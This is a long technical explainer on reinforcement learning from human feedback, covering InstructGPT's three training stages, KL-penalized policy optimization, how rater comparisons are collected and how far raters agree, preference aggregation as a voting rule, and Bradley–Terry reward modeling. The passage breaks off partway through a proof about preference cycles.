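# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Reward Models, Policy Gradients and the Alignment of Pre-trained Language Models

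## The three training stages and the concepts behind them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a machine learning model on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the standard form, people compare a language model's responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognize but hard to define, such as answering a question helpfully, where most people can pick the better of two answers without a formula for helpfulness.

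Most later work on RLHF starts from a version developed at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a family of pre-trained language models with up to 175 billion parameters, into a family called InstructGPT. The paper's three training stages became the template for what is now called post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, post-training has since grown, and leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of several kinds of training, of which RLHF is one part.

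### Why a text predictor may ignore an instruction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often about 50,000 of them according to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer from 2022. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

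$$p(s_1, \dots, s_k) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the whole passage has probability 0.18.

Pre-training fits these probabilities to a body of text that often contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook. At each position, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and adds its negative logarithm to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss does not depend on whether the text is useful to anyone.

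An example from Ouyang and colleagues shows the consequence. The prompt asks for a shopping list and then gives a recipe for stuffed zucchini, which breaks off where the cook sprinkles on the remaining cheese. GPT-3's whole response was the next step of the recipe: "Bake, uncovered, at 350° for 20-25 minutes", or until the zucchini is tender and the cheese has melted. As a prediction of how the page continues, this is excellent. As an answer it is useless. (The researchers picked the prompt from a set of 15 to show a range of tasks, but they did not pick among responses. InstructGPT did better without doing well: its response opened with the same baking instruction, then listed the ingredients, with amounts that the recipe mostly did not give.)

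Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the general reason in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): GPT-3 guesses at a pattern, as though the prompt were text on some random webpage. Many webpages contain an instruction that nobody on the page carries out. The model may still have the ability to do the task. GPT-3 often succeeded when the user worded the prompt carefully or included a few worked examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the new training as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do, since the training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pre-training. The gap has narrowed since then. Lambert credits the greater flexibility of today's pre-trained models to better mixtures of data and an extra phase of training between pre-training and post-training.

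### What goes into each stage and what comes out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pre-trained model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that raters wrote. Raters are people the developer pays to write or compare responses; the original papers often call them labelers. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, but computes it only on the response tokens. The model learns to respond to an instruction by carrying it out, in roughly the raters' manner.

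Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the limits of imitation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write. For qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity, there is also no single correct response to copy, and people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

Reward modeling makes use of that ease. It starts with prompts, several responses the model has written to each prompt, and a rater's ranking of those responses. Each ranking is split into comparisons that record which of two responses the rater preferred. The developers copy the SFT model and replace the layer that produces token probabilities with one that produces a single number, the score. They then train this copy on the comparisons to widen the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses.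 The resulting reward model can score any prompt and response, including ones no rater has seen.

The reinforcement learning stage starts with the SFT model, the reward model and a set of prompts without responses. A program draws a prompt, the language model writes a response, and the reward model scores it. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The program also keeps a frozen copy of the SFT model and subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the model in training drifts from that copy. This stage produces the model that users interact with.

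While this loop runs, the reward model scores the responses in place of human raters. This makes it practical to score hundreds of thousands of responses, but it is also the weak point of the design, because the language model learns to satisfy only a prediction of what raters would choose. Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's responses and training a new reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues did this only in part, and most of their comparisons were of responses from SFT models.

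### The language model as a policy

Reinforcement learning is older than language models and has its own vocabulary. A learner starts in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish. In CartPole, a standard exercise that Lambert uses as an example, the state is the position and motion of a cart with a pole standing on it, the action is a push to the left or right, and the reward is one point for every step that the pole stays up. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

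A language model already fits this scheme because it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which makes it a policy. The table defines the symbols used from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Reinforcement learning term |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | the prompt | the state in which an episode begins |
| $y$ | the response, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ | the action, or the series of actions |
| $\pi(y \mid x)$ | the probability that the language model in training gives to response $y$ | the policy |
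| $r(x, y)$ | the reward model's score | the reward |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model | no counterpart in CartPole |
| $\beta$ | the weight on the penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | no counterpart in CartPole |

RLHF differs from CartPole in three ways. The language model is already fluent when training starts, whereas a CartPole policy starts out random. Its reward has to be learned from people by a network instead of being supplied by the rules of the game. And in the standard setup, a response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, while a push in CartPole changes where the cart will be.

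Researchers describe how a model writes a response in two ways. In the token-level description, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, each new token is an action, and the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. A 200-token response is 200 actions. In the whole-response description, the prompt is the state, the entire response is one action, and the episode ends after that single step. This second kind of problem is called a "contextual bandit", where the context is the prompt and "bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, in which each pull gives one payout and the next pull starts afresh. The set of possible actions is enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens.

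Either way the reward model delivers one score, after the last token. In token-level terms the rewards along a response are zero, zero, zero and so on, until $r(x, y)$ arrives at the end. Reinforcement learning often also multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so that sooner counts for more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token of a 200-token response would get credit for only about 14% of the final score. Implementations of RLHF usually set $\gamma = 1$, which lets every token share in the score equally. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) this is the step that turns the one description into the other: the formal setup begins with tokens, and with no discounting and no reward before the end it becomes a contextual bandit. The probabilities agree as well, because the product rule gives

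$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

So the two descriptions share one objective, and the choice between them matters only when something happens in the middle of a response. A single score at the end is sparse feedback. It does not identify which of 200 tokens earned the credit, or which sentence was false. In robot control, by contrast, researchers usually assume that the reward for a sequence is the sum of the rewards for its steps, which lets the learning algorithm spread the reward across them, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for bringing token-level rewards to language models, partly because the bandit description misses the token-by-token way in which they write. That objection is strongest as a point about credit, because the bandit description can represent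 any policy a language model could have but has no place for a reward inside a response. In practice, researchers mix the two descriptions freely. Ouyang and colleagues call their setup a bandit environment and, in the same paragraph, apply the penalty for drifting at every token.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

That penalty needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the difference between two log-probabilities:

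$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

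The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is not a true distance because the order of the distributions matters. Swapping the two models in this example gives 0.511 nats. The divergence also grows quickly when the policy raises the probability of responses that were very unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model gave "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the policy gave it 0.5, the divergence would be 1.61 nats. If the reference probability were zero, the divergence would be infinite.

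For real responses nobody can add up $10^{470}$ terms, so the training program estimates the average from samples. The policy writes a response, the program runs the same text through the frozen model to get its probabilities, and the difference between the two log-probabilities, summed over the tokens, is the estimate. The full objective of the reinforcement learning stage is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

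Suppose that in the yes-or-no case the reward model scores "yes" at 1 and "no" at 0. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 then raises the expected reward by 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty subtracts 0.37, leaving a net gain of only 0.03. With $\beta = 0.1$, it subtracts only 0.04.

### Where the method came from and what it aligns a model to

Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 work built on several years of research, much of it by the same people. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short clips. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, training them to continue a text in a given style and to summarize. Stiennon and colleagues ran a larger study of summarization in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues kept the procedure but widened the task to nearly anything that OpenAI's customers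 typed into a test page.

With a task that broad, there is no single standard of "better", so "alignment" has a limited meaning here. Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves, rather than to broader human values. The raters were about 40 paid contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers influenced the raters' choices by writing the instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room, and customers influenced the training through the prompts they sent. Raters saw only the prompt, so they had to guess what the customer meant, and their guesses went into the training data even when they were wrong. Any two raters agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. The researchers do not claim that these were the right people to ask, and they consider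 it impossible to train one system to everyone's preferences at once.

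## Demonstrations and comparisons: the data people supply

People supply prompts, example responses, and rankings of model-written responses. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, a small amount of data compared with pre-training.

### Prompts, raters and rankings

Suitable prompts were scarce at first because GPT-3's customers seldom typed plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had raters write the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks, some combined an instruction with several worked examples, and some drew on uses that people had described when applying for access to GPT-3. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on demonstrations and put it on its test page, where customers then typed instructions. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, and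 took no more than about 200 prompts from any one user.

| Training stage | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | a demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

Raters thus made up most of the prompts used for demonstrations, while customers wrote most of those used for rankings. The 11,295 training examples are also less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers built several from one instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. More than 96% of the data was in English.

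The 40 or so raters came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. To get the job, candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank responses and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text.

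When ranking, a rater first marked each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. The rater then put all the responses in order. A ranking of $K$ responses yields

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, which is 6 for $K = 4$ and 36 for $K = 9$. The researchers dropped ties. Ranking is an economical way to collect comparisons, because the rater reads the prompt once and each response once. But the 36 comparisons are not 36 separate pieces of evidence. A rater who misreads one of nine responses can spoil eight comparisons at a stroke.

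### Fine-tuning on the demonstrations

The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for raters' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on them for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Validation loss, the next-token loss on demonstrations kept out of training, was lowest after one epoch and then rose. Developers usually stop training at this point because the model has begun to memorize its examples. But further epochs raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the responses, so the researchers chose their final SFT models by reward model score.

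A likely explanation is that validation loss measures the probability the model gives to the exact words one rater wrote. A model that has seen the same demonstrations many times puts more probability on its own wording, so its loss is high when a new demonstration phrases a good answer differently. People reading the model's responses see only what it wrote, so they don't penalize it for giving other answers a low probability. However, the 16-epoch models served mainly as a baseline, and the models that went on to reinforcement learning were fine-tuned for only two epochs, with 10% pre-training text mixed in.

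### Why raters compare instead of giving marks

InstructGPT's raters gave scores as well as rankings, but the reward model was trained on the rankings. The preference for comparisons goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same problem with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where people in early trials could not make fine numerical distinctions consistently. Comparisons don't require a numerical scale, which can differ between raters (one person's 7 may be another's 5) and drift as a rater gets tired.

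It is less clear whether comparisons also teach a model more than scores do. In Christiano and colleagues' tests with simulated feedback, comparisons worked much better than scores on robotics tasks, where rewards varied widely in size, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons "almost as useful" as numbers in synthetic tasks. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 papers, cites two earlier studies that found numerical ratings more useful than pairwise choices. The case for comparisons therefore rests mainly on how reliably people can make them.

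A comparison loses information because it records which response the rater preferred but not how strongly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic let raters state the strength of their preferences, but used this only to discard the weakest ones and counted the rest equally. Kirk and colleagues also note that most projects give raters no way to reject both responses. If both are harmful, one of them still goes into the data as the preferred response.

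### How far raters agree

A held-out group of InstructGPT raters, who produced no training data, agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons, compared with 72.6% for the training raters. The held-out raters came from the same suppliers but had not taken the screening test, so screening does not explain their agreement.

Ziegler and colleagues had far more trouble with their raters, who picked the best of four responses. The researchers agreed with the raters' choices only 38% of the time when choosing the most positive continuation of a story, and 46% of the time when choosing summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The raters also seemed to favor summaries that copied whole sentences, perhaps because copying is quick to check. Raters who share such a shortcut will agree with each other but still be wrong by the researchers' standard.

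In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to get raters to judge summaries as the researchers did. The researchers did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions. New raters received paid training, which showed them, for some comparisons, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post would miss. The team paid by the hour instead of by the comparison, gave regular feedback, answered questions in a chat room and on video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

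Figures from two-way and four-way choices are hard to compare directly, because guessing gives 50% in one case and 25% in the other. The last column of the table rescales them so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

| Project | Who is compared | Agreement | By guessing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | authors and raters, positive continuations | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
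| Ziegler and colleagues | authors and raters, Reddit summaries | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | authors with one another | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers and raters | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | training raters with one another | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers and raters | about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

The low figure for Bai and colleagues reflects their deliberate choice to let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. They spot-checked the quality of the raters' writing rather than their choices, and hoped that variety would make up for noise. When the team was choosing which raters to keep, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. One advantage over InstructGPT's design was that the raters had also written the prompts, so they knew what the person asking wanted.

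Labels would be more reliable if several raters judged each comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But they usually collected one label per comparison and covered three times as many comparisons. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons also had a single rater. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model.

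### Collecting once or repeatedly

A reward model trained only on the starting model's responses may be inaccurate on the different responses the policy writes later in training. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the Atari game Pong when they collected feedback only at the beginning. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

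Ziegler and colleagues compared the two approaches on text, with 60,000 labels for each. In one, raters judged only the original model's summaries. In the other, they judged samples from the current policy as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. The paper's introduction gives 71% as the share of the time people preferred the repeatedly updated model's Reddit summaries, though its results table gives 64% for Reddit and 65% for news articles. Both Reddit figures favor repeated collection, but the experiment was noisy. On the same Reddit task, a model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Repeated collection made no difference for continuing stories in a given style.

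Continuous collection was also hard to run. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time the team noticed a careless rater, the reward model had already learned from that rater's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting comparisons in batches instead, with a new batch only after each policy had finished training. Stiennon and colleagues did this. Bai and colleagues gave raters newly trained models roughly every week for about five weeks. Raters preferred the resulting models, although the researchers caution that the raters had probably improved during the project.

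### Whose preferences the data record

Training raters to agree with researchers makes the data more consistent, but it also means that the model learns the researchers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues were open about this, and defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". InstructGPT's raters were instructed to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same raters would have produced a different reward model if their instructions had been different.

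Nineteen of InstructGPT's raters answered a demographic survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each and Americans 17%, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The customers weren't representative of the public either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which skewed the group toward the company's networks. To test whether the reward model had only learned individual raters' tastes, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. This is good evidence that raters in this pool had similar tastes, but it doesn't show that people outside the pool share them.

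Where people do differ, a single score has to settle the matter somehow. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, ask which voting rule the standard method amounts to. With unlimited comparisons, and a model free to give every response any score, the usual loss ranks responses by Borda count:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right],$$

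the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn rival $y'$. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example. Two people out of five prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins all five votes against green and two against blue, or 7 out of 10. Blue wins three against each rival, or 6 out of 10, and green wins 2 out of 10. Red comes first, although a majority would choose blue over either alternative.

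*Jackpot!* treats this result as counterintuitive, but red has a fair claim to win, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, which critics see as a bias toward blandness. Green's role is harder to defend. Nobody ranks green first, yet if it were not on the list, blue would beat red by three votes to two. In RLHF the list consists of responses sampled from the model, often including many paraphrases of one answer, so the ranking can depend on which responses happened to be sampled.

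Data processing can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce each comparison to its majority choice before training. The method then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, and blue comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single person labels each comparison, as mostly happened with InstructGPT. If this refers to the majority in the dataset, the result offers little assurance, because that majority is one person.

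Pairwise data also don't reveal the camps. In the color example, the totals would look the same if all five people were undecided and each put blue first 60% of the time and last 40% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying hidden groups of raters requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise choices. InstructGPT's raters produced such rankings, but the method split each ranking into pairs.

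Raters can disagree for reasons other than conflicting values. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so much of the disagreement about summaries was probably oversight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have no real preference between the two responses and answer because the task requires it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's condition during the work shift the labels. A better voting rule would not fix either problem. On contested questions, though, people's preferences really do differ. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences depend on the person and the context. It also cites 2026 work in which changing the demographic mix of raters changed the trained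 model's behavior.

A wider pool of raters is therefore a sensible start, but someone still has to decide how to combine their views. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text affects that group, or training models that can adopt the preferences of a chosen group. They add that such models could still affect people outside the chosen group, and that someone would have to choose the groups. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes answering in proportion to each view's share of the population, which in the color example would mean blue about 60% of the time and red about 40%. The maximal lottery described in *Jackpot!* would always answer blue. The choice between these rules is partly ethical, and more data cannot settle it.

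### Doing without paid raters

Users reveal something about their preferences without being asked, for example by copying a response. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on such signals, which cost almost nothing to collect. But a user who copies nothing may still be satisfied, and people copy factual answers far more readily than conversation. The method therefore estimates separately how likely a user is to like a response and how likely that user is to give such a signal. Wang and colleagues tested it on feedback simulated from existing ratings, so how well it works on real users' behavior remains an open question.

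The other substitute is a language model. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a method from 2022, people write a list of principles called a constitution. A model then reads two responses and judges which one fits a principle better, which produces a comparison without a human rater. This is cheap, and anyone can read and dispute the principles, unlike the habits of 40 contractors. But as Kirk and colleagues note, the researchers themselves defined the constitution. Halpern and colleagues argue that the problem of combining preferences remains, now in choosing the principles and handling conflicts between them. When one principle favors a frank answer and another a cautious one, how the judging model balances them depends on its earlier training.

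## The reward model: turning comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a separate number for each response, but raters supply comparisons. Reward modeling assumes that each response has a hidden score and estimates it from the raters' choices. It links scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

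### From choices to a loss

Suppose that every response has a true score, and that a rater perceives the score with a random error $\epsilon$. The rater prefers $y_w$ to its rival $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose") whenever

$$r(x, y_w) + \epsilon_w > r(x, y_l) + \epsilon_l.$$

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, add the assumption that the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the choice the probability

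$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and large gaps give probabilities near 0 or 1.

Nobody knows the true scores, so the training program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing the average negative logarithm of their probabilities:

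$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

Suppose the reward model scores two responses at 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. If the rater does, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the rater chooses the second, which the model gave a probability of 0.27, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$.

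If $g$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the derivative of the loss with respect to $g$ is $-(1 - \sigma(g))$. Each training step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
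| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A choice that contradicts the scores in the example thus pushes on the gap nearly three times as hard as one that confirms them. If 73% of raters prefer the first response, the frequent weak pushes to widen the gap cancel the rarer strong pushes to narrow it, and the gap stays at 1. In general, the gap settles at the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer the first response. If all of them prefer it, every push widens the gap, which keeps growing as long as training continues. Most comparisons have a single label and so look unanimous, and their scores stay moderate only because of what the network learns from similar comparisons.

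### What the scores can and cannot express

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 1, so the loss and the gradient stay the same. The comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the scores. Since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt. If a poem scores 2 and a recipe written for another prompt scores 1, the comparisons alone do not show that the poem is the better response.

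Multiplying the scores does change the predicted probability. Doubling both widens the gap from 1 to 2 and raises the probability to 0.88. The assumed noise sets the unit in which scores are measured. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as the special case in which the noise is logistic and its scale is fixed at 1.

Zeng and colleagues point out that fixing the score of one reference response is enough to make the solution unique. Developers usually fix an average instead. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their raters' demonstrations. A score of zero then means roughly "as good as a demonstration". The shift does not change which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward. But the reinforcement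 learning program uses the absolute scores, so a large arbitrary offset would make training harder.

### Building and training the network

The layer that replaces the token probabilities is a single set of weights $\eta$. It converts the long vector $\phi(x, y)$ that the network computes for a text, often taken at the final token, into one number:

$$r(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y).$$

Liu, Shi and Sun report that the vector has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. They note that if the vectors stayed fixed, fitting $\eta$ would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two vectors. In practice, training changes the whole network, so the model also learns which features of a response to represent.

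Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This was a problem because the researchers also used the reward model as the starting point for PPO's value function, a network that predicts the score a response will receive. Using 175 billion parameters for both networks would also have greatly increased the computation PPO required. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models trained reliably and produced equally strong policies. For historical reasons, the final reward model began as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets such as question-answering tests, but starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results.

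The rankings needed more care, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, the model met the same response in up to eight separate updates and overfitted in a single pass. They therefore put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

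The network processes each response once instead of eight times, and validation accuracy improved greatly. The factor in front also keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as one with four. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but a second pass through the data quickly caused overfitting.

That last finding may not hold for other models and data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with many different settings, and eight of their eighteen best had gone through the data twice.

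### How well the scores predict people's choices

InstructGPT's reward models predicted raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy for raters whose comparisons they were trained on and 69.6% for new raters. This is about as well as a second rater would do, since two raters agreed 72.6% of the time.

The model may still have had room to improve. The best possible model, which always picks the response most raters prefer, would be right about 84% of the time if every comparison were equally hard. It would be right only 73% of the time if raters were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

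Stiennon and colleagues measured how the reward model's accuracy grows with data and model size, using 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and seven model sizes from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. If the trend continued, gaining five more points from data alone would take about 23 times as many comparisons. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, was nearly as accurate as a single person.

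"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also tested what its reward model had learned. When the roles of the people in a summary were swapped, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When raters made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. Although it had trained only on Reddit posts, it matched raters' choices on news articles 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%). However, the reward models matched raters' choices only 62% of the time when both summaries came from policies trained with human feedback. Such pairs are harder to judge because both summaries are usually good, and they are the kind that a reward model has to score during reinforcement learning. Older alternatives did worse. ROUGE, a standard measure of word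 overlap with a reference summary, fell to about 50% on these pairs, no better than guessing.

### Testing the assumptions

When comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, this training recovers the true scores given enough data, according to work reviewed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). Real comparisons depart from the model in several ways.

One assumption is that all raters share a single scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states that this requires raters' personal biases to follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair of responses. A reward model therefore gives two responses the same score both when they are nearly identical and when raters are evenly split between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that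 affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was, and proves that hidden context leads to the Borda ranking described earlier.

It is easier to account for raters who differ in how carefully they judge than for raters who differ in what they prefer. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant that gives each rater $u$ a reliability $\gamma_u$ and predicts the rater's choice with probability $\sigma(\gamma_u (r_w - r_l))$. When two scores differ by 1, a rater with reliability 2 picks the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and one with reliability 0.2 picks it only 55% of the time. The less careful rater's choices have less influence on the learned scores, but the variant still assumes that the same underlying scores apply to both raters.

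A single score also rules out cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose that each of these preferences has the same probability $t$. Each of the three score gaps then equals $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, but the gaps must add up to zero:

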